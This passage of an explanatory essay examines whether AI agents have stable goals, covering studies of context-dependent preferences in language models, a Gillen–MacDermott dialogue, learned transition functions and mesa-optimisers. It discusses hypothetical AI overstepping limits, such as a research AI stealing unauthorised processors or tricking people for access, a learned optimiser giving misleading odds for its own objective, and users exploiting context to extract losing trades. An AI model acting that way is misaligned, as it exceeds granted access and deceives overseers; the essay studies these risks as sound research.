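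This condition restricts behaviour only if the list comes from something other than the agent's choices, because a list that forbids everything except what the agent picks would fit any behaviour. It is also easy to write the wrong list. Bossert and Suzumura criticise an earlier proposal under which a polite guest never takes the option she likes best if it is the only one of its kind. Given one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange, even if everyone else at the table wanted it.

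### What the repair costs

A modeller who splits outcomes by context has to decide when an option on one menu is the same as an option on another. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic way to decide this and rely on intuition.

If we split outcomes by context without limit, the axioms would rule out no behaviour, and even moderate splitting adds many parameters. With 50 outcomes, an agent's utility function has 48 free numbers once we fix the ends of the scale. If the same outcomes count separately in five contexts, there are 250 outcomes and 248 free numbers. We can infer 48 numbers from the agent's choices within each context, or 240 in all. The other eight determine how the five scales line up, and we can infer them only from choices between contexts. If the agent never makes such a choice, we can set those eight numbers however we like.

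The axioms also no longer constrain how the agent's choices in one place relate to its choices in another. In the earlier example, the delivery robot was indifferent between delivering a parcel late and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of delivering it on time and a 30% chance of losing it. If "late in the city" and "late in the village" are separate outcomes, we could observe the robot in the city for a year and learn nothing about the risks it will take in the village. To avoid being late, it could accept up to a 1% chance of losing a parcel in one place and up to a 60% chance in the other without violating any axiom.

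A modeller loses less predictive power if the context changes an agent's choices according to a general rule. If we know that a guest avoids taking the last of anything, we can predict that she will leave the last pear or the last chair. The loss therefore depends on how strongly the context affects the agent and on whether those effects follow a pattern.

### Five language models in five contexts

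In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured how language models' choices change with context, using more than 1.2 million paired choices from five models. Each question appeared either by itself, which they call the neutral context, or as part of one of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models were not asked to play a character, and they could reason within the task before answering A or B.

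In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were more factual, such as which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, for 300 comparisons in total. They found a statistically significant shift in 37% of all comparisons and in 31% of those on the factual questions.

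About 5% of comparisons would show a significant shift by chance alone. To see how much ordinary variation adds, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 (70B) with other changes. Adjusting the randomness of the model's answers produced significant shifts in 5% of comparisons, paraphrasing the question in 10%, and changing the context in 37%.

The shifts also went in the same direction for every model. Compared with its own average, each model favoured countries in the Global South more when writing a video script and countries in the Global North more in the neutral context. A bare question is therefore another context with its own slant, and doesn't reveal a model's underlying preferences. This matters for Mazeika and colleagues' results because they fitted their utilities to answers to bare questions.

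The other experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, covering human lives, money, animals, powers for AI, world events and the model's own survival. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities in each context. The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is unsurprising, because the list includes outcomes as different as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The finer order was less stable, especially for outcomes about animals, human life and the model's survival. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing the death of one person from a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

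The exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than the order of the outcomes did. Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero in every context, so they could calculate an exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest exchange rate in the five contexts by the smallest. The median ratio, averaged over the models, was 2.47.

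| Model | Country comparisons that shifted | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest, median pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15 of 60 | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 22 of 60 | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 21 of 60 | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 70% | 3.68 |

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme contexts. The typical shift between two randomly chosen contexts was a factor of 1.55. Some of the 2.47 is probably noise, since the largest of five imperfect estimates would exceed the smallest even if the context had no effect. A tenth of pairs had ratios above 20, which may come from outcomes with utilities close to zero, where a small change in utility greatly changes the ratio. The exchange rate between money and human life, which is less prone to this problem, varied by a factor of 1.89.

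It is less clear that the models' goals changed. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user expects. A model with the single fixed goal of writing what the user expects would also give different answers in a Reddit post and a school essay, much as the man invited to tea changes his mind although his tastes stay the same. Under either explanation, it is equally hard to predict what the model will do in a new context.

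### Losing money between contexts

An agent whose exchange rates depend on the context can lose money, much as Maurice can by cycling through his three holidays. Suppose an agent values one unit of good X at 10 units of good Y when it is at work and 24.7 units when it is at home. It starts with one X and 100 Y.

| Context | Trade | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 100 |
| Work | Sells X for 10 Y | 0 | 110 |
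| Home | Buys X for 24.7 Y | 1 | 85.3 |

The agent has lost 14.7 Y in one round, and if it always prefers more Y, it would regard this as a loss in either context. After six rounds it has 11.8 Y left. In the seventh it sells X again and doesn't have enough Y to buy it back. With the more typical ratio of 1.55, it would lose 5.5 Y a round. A modeller can write the context into the outcomes and call each trade consistent, but the agent still loses the same amount of Y.

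The loss depends on who controls the order of the trades. If the agent could buy X at work for 10 Y and sell it at home for 24.7, it would gain 14.7 Y. It could also avoid the loss by remembering what it sold X for, or by anticipating that it will want X back. Trhlik and colleagues did not offer the models they tested any such trades, and fitted utilities are only a rough guide to the prices a model would accept. But a language model's user writes the prompt, so someone who wants to exploit the model can often choose its context as well, which Maurice's trader could not do to him.

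### When the other option is the context

A model's ranking can change with the pairing of options as well as with the writing task. In the ladder tests by Ajayi and colleagues, improving a statement often didn't make models choose it more frequently over an unrelated one. Models passed only 59.5% of ladder comparisons, averaged over 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Yet when choosing directly between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so their knowledge of which version was better didn't reliably carry over to comparisons with something unrelated. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each pairing may trigger its own response to the framing.

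Most of the failures seem to have been small. A curve that never falls fitted the models' choices closely on average, which suggests that preferences usually moved in the right direction, with some dips. The failure rate varied by topic. Models that reasoned passed 89% of the comparisons about life and species and 39% of those about personal freedom, although the first topic had only four ladders and the second only three.

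Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Their evidence against scale is fairly good, since Llama 3.1 (8B) passed 60.0% of comparisons without reasoning, slightly more than the far more capable GPT-5.4 passed with reasoning. The evidence for reasoning is more mixed. All three sizes of GPT-5.4 improved a lot with it, but other models improved little or got worse.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
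|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning may also make a model more consistent within a context but not between contexts. The five models Trhlik and colleagues studied reasoned before they answered, and the most capable was still the most sensitive to context.

### Stable goals or learned habits

These experiments used short questions, and an AI that works on a project for months might behave differently. The AI safety researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discussed such a system in a dialogue they published unfinished. Gillen claimed that a highly capable AI will have long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that goals tied to a context are unstable once the agent reflects on them.

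They agree that some tasks require goal-directed behaviour. To complete a six-month machine learning project, an AI has to break the objective into parts, test its ideas and revise its plans. They disagree about how far this behaviour would spread. Suppose the AI needs more computing power and finds processors on a server it has no right to use. It might look for passwords, try to trick someone into giving it access, and keep trying other methods until one works.

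MacDermott thinks an AI could know exactly how to do this and never have a reason to, because how much a system knows is separate from how widely it plans. It might choose chess moves by searching ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard. Training could likewise produce a good researcher from many habits that work well together, without a general search through everything the system knows. On this view, a system becomes more capable mostly by learning better habits. For example, a chess program with excellent learned judgements of positions beats one with a few crude rules, even if both search ahead in the same way.

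Gillen at first took this to mean an AI with a rule against seizing computing power. He accepts that such an AI could exist and remain stable, but thinks training the rule into it would be as hard as training in the right goal. MacDermott meant an AI that never thinks of seizing computing power, rather than one that considers it and rejects it.

Gillen's main argument is that researchers constantly run into obstacles nobody has met before, where a memorised plan is least useful. A capable research AI must therefore be able to notice that it lacks something, work out where to get it and use it to continue. It can learn to do this only from a huge variety of examples, which should make the skill general enough to work on almost any obstacle, including a shortage of processors. Gillen says that in a truly novel project he could find more than ten steps further from the training data than the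 theft would be. MacDermott had no refutation, though both admitted that they needed a better definition of "further".

MacDermott later replied that how widely a system can apply a skill depends on how it stores what it knows. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name, and its plans could have similar gaps. Gillen agrees about individual facts, but not about general methods for finding a missing fact, such as thinking of related things or asking where one might look it up. He expects these methods to be available in every context because a researcher uses them all the time.

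### Three thought experiments

MacDermott also described three ways in which training might shape an AI's behaviour without giving it a new goal:

- Developers train a capable AI to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains that word. MacDermott thinks it would learn a simple rule for those prompts, and wouldn't search for the best strategy for saying "blah".
- They train it never to use the letter "g" in its reasoning. It might then use "graph aggregation" less often in its research, simply because it can't write the name.
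- They reward it for research in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It might then overlook good ideas that don't fit the style, without having any goal of imitating him.

Gillen initially replied that an AI might say "blah" because it finds the word beautiful or fears punishment, and that we can't tell which from its behaviour alone. He later changed his mind about this case, since making an AI say a single word might take only a very small change to the network. He still doubts that such habits would last when they get in the way of difficult work. After six months, the AI with the Schmidhuber style might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and deliberately practise having them. If the style were one of its goals, the AI would have no reason to correct it.

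This last point weakens the claim that an AI must abandon context-dependent goals once it reflects on them. The AI may drop a habit when it discovers the habit's drawbacks, but it would want to keep a goal of doing research only by legitimate means. One reader of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* argues more generally that an agent that cares about following a norm will give a low score to any plan to stop caring about it. The reader also mentions a competing hypothesis, that even a weak concern for the distant future would eventually override an agent's other concerns as it grew smarter, but has not found a good argument for it.

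### Why a goal would stay fixed

Gillen's claims are a version of an assumption that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Many writers imagine an artificial general intelligence as a set of skills inside a "wrapper", an outer process that has one permanent goal and selects skills to achieve it. A chess skill, for example, has the aim of winning games, while the wrapper determines when to play. Nothing inside the wrapper can change its goal.

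People's goals appear to change over the years, often with their approval, and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than other apes. An agent that already has a permanent goal would want to protect it, but this doesn't explain how the agent came to have one. The VNM axioms don't explain it either, because preferences can be consistent without being fixed, as nostalgebraist notes. This matters because an AI whose goals changed as people's do might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

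One answer is that changing goals tend to become stable. A reply to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* gives the example of Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Human Alice has a reason to chain the werewolf up or find a cure. The two might also agree on a compromise and follow it permanently, which could be better for both than undoing each other's work every month. Similarly, the agent that trades X and Y would rather settle on one exchange rate than keep losing 14.7 Y a round, although it would prefer a different rate at work than at home.

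This argument works best when the goals compete for the same things. An AI that cares about rhyme when it writes poems and about speed when it writes code has little to gain by merging the two goals. Another reply is that learning systems naturally have a range of values that depend on the situation and develop as new situations arise. For example, someone may find that ordinary rules such as "don't steal" don't help them choose a charity. They might then adopt a new principle, test it against the old rules, and limit it wherever they conflict. On this account, an agent uses its existing values to help choose new ones, so it can approve of changes to its goals.

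An agent's goals can also seem to change when it is only learning about a fixed goal. Suppose a robot wants to do whatever its owner would approve of, but isn't sure what that is. The robot will change its ranking of errands whenever the owner corrects it, but its underlying goal will stay the same. A modeller who records only the ranking will have to keep updating it.

No theorem links stability under reflection to maximising a single function, as one participant in the discussion notes, and that participant hopes the link is false. They also doubt that shifting goals would make an AI safe, because an agent whose goals keep changing will still find resources useful for most of them.

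### What would favour each side

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, which questions common arguments that AI will seize power, separates two properties that people in this dispute often treat as one. A system is behaviourally flexible if it can get around obstacles, and internally coherent if its parts all work towards the same end. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If someone moves the lever farther away and the rat walks six steps to reach it, the rat is pursuing an end and not just repeating a movement. But a system could overcome obstacles just as well while pursuing a different end each week. Success at difficult tasks is therefore evidence of flexibility, but only tests in several contexts can show whether the system's ends stay the same.

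Some observations would help to decide between Gillen and MacDermott:

- An AI that is good at research meets an obstacle it can overcome only by a method from outside research, which nobody has trained it to use or avoid. Gillen's view predicts that it will usually find the method and try it. MacDermott's view allows it to stop, or to keep trying ordinary research methods, even if it can describe the other method when asked.
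- Someone points out to an AI that a habit is making its work worse. If it corrects the habit and the correction carries over to unrelated tasks, that favours Gillen. If the habit returns whenever the task changes, that favours MacDermott.
- Someone shows an AI the different exchange rates it uses in different contexts and lets it reflect. Settling on one rate, and using it later without a reminder, would suggest that goals tied to a context are unstable.
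- Researchers examine the network directly. MacDermott proposes training a model to carry out some complicated procedure, then adding the "blah" rule and checking whether the model adapts the procedure or bypasses it.

Some of these results would be easy to misread. An AI that leaves someone else's processors alone may never have thought of taking them, or it may have a stable goal that includes a rule against theft. Its stated reasoning might show which, if it accurately reflects how the AI decided. An AI that does take them may be planning towards a goal, or it may be repeating something it learned from examples of hacking. As Gillen says, we have to know a lot about a system's training to be sure that an obstacle is new to it, and we have to see it overcome many different obstacles before concluding that it plans robustly.

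## How a learned transition function comes to carry optimisation

Every departure from the axioms so far has concerned what an agent wants. The probabilities of outcomes have not been part of the argument, because the VNM theorem takes them as given and the three-part model of an agent puts them in the transition function. This division worked well for the delivery robot because the planner did all the optimising.

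A robot has to learn how likely each outcome of its actions is, and its estimates may be skewed towards outcomes that some goal ranks highly. Someone who reads only the utility function will then misjudge what the robot is going to do. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that reinforcement learning researchers often define a world model as a learned transition function plus a learned predictor of rewards. The same training run often produces both, so keeping the goal out of the transition function takes some care.

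### Learning only from successes

Suppose the robot's owner records 200 trips on which the robot chose its road by tossing a coin, and then deletes every trip that wasn't on time.

| | Trips | On time | On time, among the trips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 100 | 50 | 50 out of 50 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 10 | 10 out of 10 |

A model trained on the remaining 60 trips estimates the shortcut's chance of an on-time delivery at 100% instead of 10%. It also estimates 100% for the main road, so a planner that relies on the model would take the shortcut to save a cent of electricity.

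Recording more trips doesn't help if the owner keeps deleting the failures. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a similar problem with agents that learn to predict which action came before a given total reward. The user asks for a high reward, and the agent takes the action it predicts. In the paper's example, a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the records that paid 1 came from the gamble, so even with infinite data, an agent asked for a reward of 1 would gamble a third of the time and average about −0.17.

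The same filter does no harm if the robot only copies actions. Of the 60 successful trips, 50 used the main road. A robot that takes the main road five times in six arrives on time 43% of the time, up from 30%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact copying never lowers the success rate. The filter does harm when the robot treats the luck on those trips as a property of the road, because copying the actions "cannot re-create the luck" (Russo, 2026). Russo attributes failures like the gambling example to a poor definition of success, since "a reward of 1" leaves out how much the gamble loses when it fails.

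When a language model writes, choosing a word always has the same effect, which is to add that word to the text. Training a model on its own successful answers therefore can't teach it the wrong probability for that effect, although the answers may still be bad for other reasons.

Paster and colleagues also prove that asking for an outcome reliably produces it only if the odds of each next state are the same in the selected records as in all records. The shortcut fails this condition because it works 100% of the time in the selected records but only 10% of the time in all records. They propose sorting histories into groups that reveal nothing about luck, then asking for a group's average reward instead of a single history's. In the gambling example, this raised the agent's average reward from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.

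### How far value shifts the odds

Deleting failures is the extreme case of a method called control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains in detail. The modeller treats "everything went well" as an observed fact and works out which actions and events probably led to it. After shifting the rewards so that none is above zero, we say that a step with reward $r$ goes well with probability $e^r$. Let $V(s')$ be the logarithm of the probability that everything goes well from state $s'$ onwards. If we then assume that everything did go well, the odds of the next state become

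$$T_V(s'|s,a)=\frac{T(s'|s,a)\,e^{V(s')}}{\sum_{x}T(x|s,a)\,e^{V(x)}}$$

Each state's true probability is multiplied by $e^{V}$, and the sum underneath makes the results add up to 1. Adding a constant to every value changes nothing, so we can give a lost parcel a value of 0 and an on-time delivery a value of 2. For the shortcut, the chance of arriving on time becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times e^{2}}{0.1\times e^{2}+0.9\times e^{0}}=\frac{0.739}{1.639}\approx 0.45$$

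The 10% has become 45%. If success had a value of 4, it would be 86%, and higher values would bring it closer to the 100% that the owner got by deleting failures. Doubling every utility therefore changes the robot's predictions, whereas it would make no difference for a VNM agent.

A planner that uses these odds takes too many risks. Multiply the robot's original utilities by ten, so that on time is worth 10, late 7 and lost 0. With the true odds, the shortcut averages 1, far less than a certain late delivery. Exact inference instead scores each option by the logarithm of its average $e^V$, which for the shortcut is

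$$\log(0.1\times e^{10}+0.9\times e^{0})\approx 7.7$$

The robot now prefers the shortcut to a delivery that is certain to be late, and it loses nine parcels in ten. An agent that knew the true odds and had a risk-seeking exponential utility would make the same choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that exact inference favours risk when transitions involve chance.

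Levine solves this by holding the transition function at the true probabilities and letting only the policy change. The planner then uses average values again, and the shortcut scores 1. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes one approximation that keeps the model's own dynamics and another that lets them change, which tilts them towards high-value states again.

### Measuring the optimisation in the model

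The distance between the tilted odds and the true ones gives a measure of how much optimisation the model holds. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_{s'}T_V(s'|s,a)\log\frac{T_V(s'|s,a)}{T(s'|s,a)}$$

The shortcut has a divergence of $0.45\log(0.45/0.1)+0.55\log(0.55/0.9)$, or about 0.41 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The model trained only on successes has a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, the same as picking the best of ten equally likely outcomes.

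This measure suits the problem because the tilted odds are exactly those that maximise the average value minus the divergence.

| Chance of on time in the model | Average value | Divergence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

Levine interprets this as an agent that assumes it can control the world as well as its own actions, but is penalised for departing from the true dynamics. The 0.41 nats measure the model's contribution to the optimisation, separate from the planner's choice of road.

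The divergence measures a shift in the model's predictions, while the real chance of arriving on time is still 10%. The shift affects parcels only when a planner acts on it. The divergence also doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates that chance, since a model that put it at 1% would differ from the truth too, by about 0.07 nats. To call the shift optimisation towards on-time delivery, we also have to check that the average value rose, as it did here from 0.20 to 0.90. We also need to know the true odds, which usually means driving the road many times.

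### Robot models that predict success

Datasets for training robots consist mostly of successful demonstrations, though few developers delete failures as deliberately as the robot's owner. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of models that generate a video of what will happen after a robot acts. They spoiled actions that work, for example by weakening the robot's grip or making it let go too early, and checked whether the video still showed success.

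Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the score of the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo for completing ordinary tasks from 14 to 92 out of 100. Its score for showing failure when the action should fail dropped from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger version scored 12.8 on failures both before and after this training, so the extra demonstrations can't be the only cause of low scores on failures.

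Such errors matter when developers use a world model to choose the best robot policy. In *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline models overestimated success most for policies that usually fail, because the models generated videos of completed grasps where the robot had missed. A model trained further on altered actions predicted success rates with an average error of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline.

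The best way to detect the problem is to start twice from the same situation, change only the action, and carry out both versions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, did this in simulation and on a real robot arm by altering successful demonstrations. They then trained the models on what had actually happened. In one set of simulated tasks, the model's average predictions changed as follows, where 1 stands for success:

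| Training | Actions that succeed | Actions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| With altered actions and their results | 0.582 | 0.300 |

Before the repair, the model barely distinguished actions that fail from actions that work. After it, the share of failing actions rated above 0.5 fell from 80% to 30%, although the average over four training runs was 38%. The repaired model also rejected more actions that work, 38% instead of 31%. When the real arm had to pick up and place a cup, the predicted video looked closer to success in 10 of 30 failures, down from 27.

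Better predictions did not reliably make the robots better at their tasks. In one kitchen simulation, training that improved the predictions reduced the number of times the robot opened a drawer from 28 in 30 attempts to 17 in 30.

### Training the model on return

Some developers deliberately bias a model's predictions towards good outcomes. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) do this to make agents explore. An agent that fits a model to its experience and then acts on that model may never discover the model's mistakes. Suppose the robot would deliver 90% of parcels on time by the canal road, but after bad luck on its first few trips it estimates the chance at 20%. It then takes the main road every day, predicts those trips accurately, and never collects the data that would correct its estimate for the canal road.

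In 1982 the control theorists P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed offsetting this with a deliberate bias. After $t$ steps, the agent chooses the model $p$ that maximises

$$\alpha\,J(p)+\frac{1}{t}\sum\log p(s'|s,a)$$

$J(p)$ is the highest expected reward the agent could get if $p$ were true, and the sum measures how well $p$ fits the steps it has observed. Suppose only the shortcut is open, an on-time delivery earns a reward of 1 and a lost parcel 0, and 10% of past trips were on time. The agent estimates the chance of an on-time delivery at 10% when $\alpha=0$, about 11% when $\alpha=0.1$, and about 32% when $\alpha=1$. A fixed $\alpha$ leaves the same bias even after a million trips. Kumar and Becker's proof that the agent ends up with the true model and the best policy therefore requires $\alpha$ to shrink towards zero, but more slowly than $1/t$.

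Mete and colleagues turned this idea into a loss function for neural networks. The agent imagines histories with its current model, and training then strengthens the transitions that led to better results than expected:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\sum_{\ell}A_\ell\,\log p(s_{\ell+1}|s_\ell,a_\ell)-\eta\sum_\ell H\big(p(\cdot|s_\ell,a_\ell)\big)$$

The advantage $A_\ell$ is how much better the imagined future turns out than the agent's estimate for state $s_\ell$. The entropy $H$ measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next states. If we replace $p(s_{\ell+1}|s_\ell,a_\ell)$ with the policy's probability for an action, $\pi(a_\ell|s_\ell)$, we get the loss that trains the policy. The transition function is therefore trained much as if the agent could choose the next state.

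Several things limit the optimism. The usual loss still trains the model to fit real data, and the entropy term discourages it from putting all its probability on one favourable outcome. Mete and colleagues also set $\alpha$ to only 0.0001 and found that 0.1 gave poor results. But they kept $\alpha$ constant, so Kumar and Becker's proof doesn't cover their method.

They tested the method on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, DreamerV3, a leading agent of this type, averaged 97% and the optimistic version averaged 153%. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of the gain, so the average overstates how broadly the method helped. The optimistic agent did better in 14 games, worse in 11 and the same in one. In Krull its average score doubled while its median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very good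 runs must have raised the average.

Optimism looks promising as a way to explore, but the results are uneven. Exploration should help most in games that rarely give rewards. In one of these, Private Eye, the average score rose from 894 to 1,676, although the median stayed at 100. With much longer training, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as the original. A second agent, STORM, improved only from 76% to 81% overall, but it scored for the first time in Freeway, another game with rare rewards.

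One could test for this kind of tilt by retraining the model on the same trips with a different reward. If the model only fits the data, its odds for the shortcut will stay the same, but if training also pushes it towards high returns, the odds will change with the reward.

### When another part corrects the tilt

Earlier work shows why inspecting the transition function alone can be misleading. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes training the model and the policy on a single objective, because a more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy. The objective rewards imagined histories for high returns and penalises transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. The model that scores best on this objective assigns each history a probability proportional to its true probability times its return.

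Suppose an on-time delivery earns a reward of 1 and a lost parcel 0.1, since the method needs positive rewards. The best model for this objective gives the shortcut a 53% chance of arriving on time. With the original rewards, the shortcut's value under this model would be 0.57, three times the true average of 0.19. The agent instead uses the logarithm of the reward plus $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $q$ the model's. In this one-step example, the average is exactly $\log 0.19$, so the added term cancels the model's optimism.

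Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the corrected objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. In practice the agent doesn't know $p$, so it trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones, and the guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. They contrast their method with the earlier VMBPO, which also trains the model and policy together but favours risky policies. Two agents with similarly optimistic models could therefore behave very differently.

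### Optimisers inside the modelled world

A transition function can carry optimisation even if every number in it is correct. Suppose the city hires an operator who guides robots around the hazards on the shortcut, so that 70% of parcels sent that way now arrive on time. A robot that has recorded enough trips will learn this figure. If it then chooses its road by tossing a coin, it will arrive on time 60% of the time, twice as often as a coin toss achieved before the operator was hired, although its planner is no better. The learned odds for the shortcut diverge from the odds without the operator by about 1.03 nats, and this time the difference reflects a real change in the odds.

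The robot's records don't include the operator as a separate item, so the operator's decisions are recorded only as part of what happens next. The model's forecast is accurate as long as the operator wants the parcels to arrive. If the city starts paying the operator to keep robots off the shortcut, the forecast will fail even though the road hasn't changed. One could detect the operator from the outside by blocking the usual way round a hazard, because an operator would look for another way round, whereas the road would just get worse if there were no operator.

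Other agents enter a model in the same way. If a chess program treats its opponent's reply as part of the next position, its transition function includes the opponent's attempts to win. The model can also include the agent's own later decisions. If the robot can turn back when it meets a traffic jam, its estimate for the main road already includes that choice, and the estimate will change if the robot's goal does.

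The essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* uses this to show how a prohibition could be built into the transition function. Suppose developers train an agent's model to predict that if the agent deceives people or secretly modifies itself, everything will end with a very bad result. The prediction is false, but the developers deliberately leave it uncorrected. The agent knows that it could repair its model. It chooses not to because it predicts that its repaired self would go on to do forbidden things, and the unrepaired model predicts that those would lead to disaster.

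This agent's utility function contains no rule against deception. The essay does not offer the example as a safety plan. The example seems fragile because it works only if the agent foresees that repairing its model would lead to forbidden actions.

Another worry is that a powerful predictor could contain an optimiser that nobody put there. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser.

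A learned optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might head for the red objects instead.

A predictor could also learn to optimise. To predict the moves of a strong chess player, a network may have to search for strong moves. This is harmless if the search serves only to make the prediction accurate. But a network might choose its predictions to serve another objective, one that favoured accurate predictions throughout training. It would then give correct odds in familiar situations, but in a new situation it might give inaccurate odds that serve the other objective.

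Hubinger and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that a learned transition function could itself carry out optimisation, and said that the conditions for this were poorly understood. They define optimisation by what happens inside a system, so accurate predictions can't rule it out. To confirm it, researchers would have to find a search process inside the network. Errors on unfamiliar cases that all served the same end would be a reason to look for one.

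### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can also influence the event it describes. Suppose the robot publishes a forecast every morning of the chance that a parcel sent by the shortcut will arrive on time. If the forecast is 50% or more, a repair crew maintains the road and 80% of parcels arrive on time. If it is lower, the crew doesn't come and only 10% do. Forecasts of 80% and 10% would therefore both be accurate. Zidan and colleagues list this problem, known as reflexivity, among the fundamental difficulties for world models in business and finance.

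Both forecasts match the facts perfectly, but they don't score equally well. Developers often score a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, where lower is better. On average the 10% forecast scores 0.33 and the 80% forecast scores 0.50, because a 90% likely loss is easier to predict than an 80% likely success. If training keeps whichever forecaster scores better, it will keep the one whose forecasts lead to lost parcels, even though nobody gave it the goal of losing them.

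Training on a fixed set of old records can't give a model an incentive to influence what it predicts, because its forecasts don't affect those records. The incentive appears when forecasts change the later data and training selects forecasters by how well they do on those data. Even if each forecaster learns only from its daily score, keeping the forecasters with the best scores over a whole year favours any whose forecasts happen to make later days easier to predict.

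The robot's owner could detect the influence by keeping the forecast secret on randomly chosen days. If fewer parcels arrive on time on those days, publishing the forecast affects the result. Testing whether training favoured a particular result requires a second experiment, in which the owner trains forecasters with different scoring rules and checks whether they settle on different forecasts that each come true.

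### Is this only prediction error?

One could object that a model which turns 10% into 45% is simply wrong, and that calling the mistake "optimisation" adds nothing. The mathematics gives this objection some support. Take any wrong odds $Q$ that treat the same outcomes as possible as the true odds $T$ do, and define

$$V(s')=\log\frac{Q(s'|s,a)}{T(s'|s,a)}$$

The reweighting formula then produces $Q$ exactly, so any mistake can look like a preference, much as any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

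The claim says more when the same values have to explain many mistakes. Suppose a model covers 20 roads with three possible outcomes each. Each road has two probabilities that can be wrong independently, so describing all the errors could take 40 numbers. If a single set of values for on time, late and lost accounts for every error, two numbers are enough, because one of the three values can be set to zero. Accidental errors would be very unlikely to fit such a pattern. They also respond differently to new data and new goals:

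| Why the odds are wrong | After more data of the same kind | After a change in what counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trips | The error shrinks | The odds stay the same |
| Training only on successes | The error remains | The odds change |
| Training partly on return, with constant $\alpha$ | The error remains | The odds change |

A planner may also seek out accidental errors in the learned transition function that favour its goal, but then the planner does the optimising, and the errors as a whole do not favour any particular goal.

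By these standards, the robot video models are a doubtful case. Xu and colleagues prove that if the training data show only one action in each situation, a model that ignores actions can fit the results as well as any other. Trained on data full of successes, such a model would predict success for good and bad actions alike, without giving extra weight to valuable outcomes. The models they tested on another set of tasks rated almost every action as a failure, including 99% of those that worked. This looks more like an inability to distinguish between actions than a consistent bias towards predicting success. The developers' choice of demonstrations may still explain why the mistakes are so often optimistic.

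Treating the problem as a general excess of optimism can also lead to the wrong fix. When Xu and colleagues labelled all their altered actions as failures, including 580 that had succeeded, the model's average rating for successful actions fell to 0.147. The gap between its ratings of successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 when the labels were correct.

The objection doesn't apply to the operator or the repair crew, because the odds in those examples are accurate. More data would only make the robot surer that 70% of parcels arrive on time by the shortcut. To predict what will happen after the operator's pay changes, the robot has to know that an operator exists and what the operator wants.

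## When a planner exploits errors in its model

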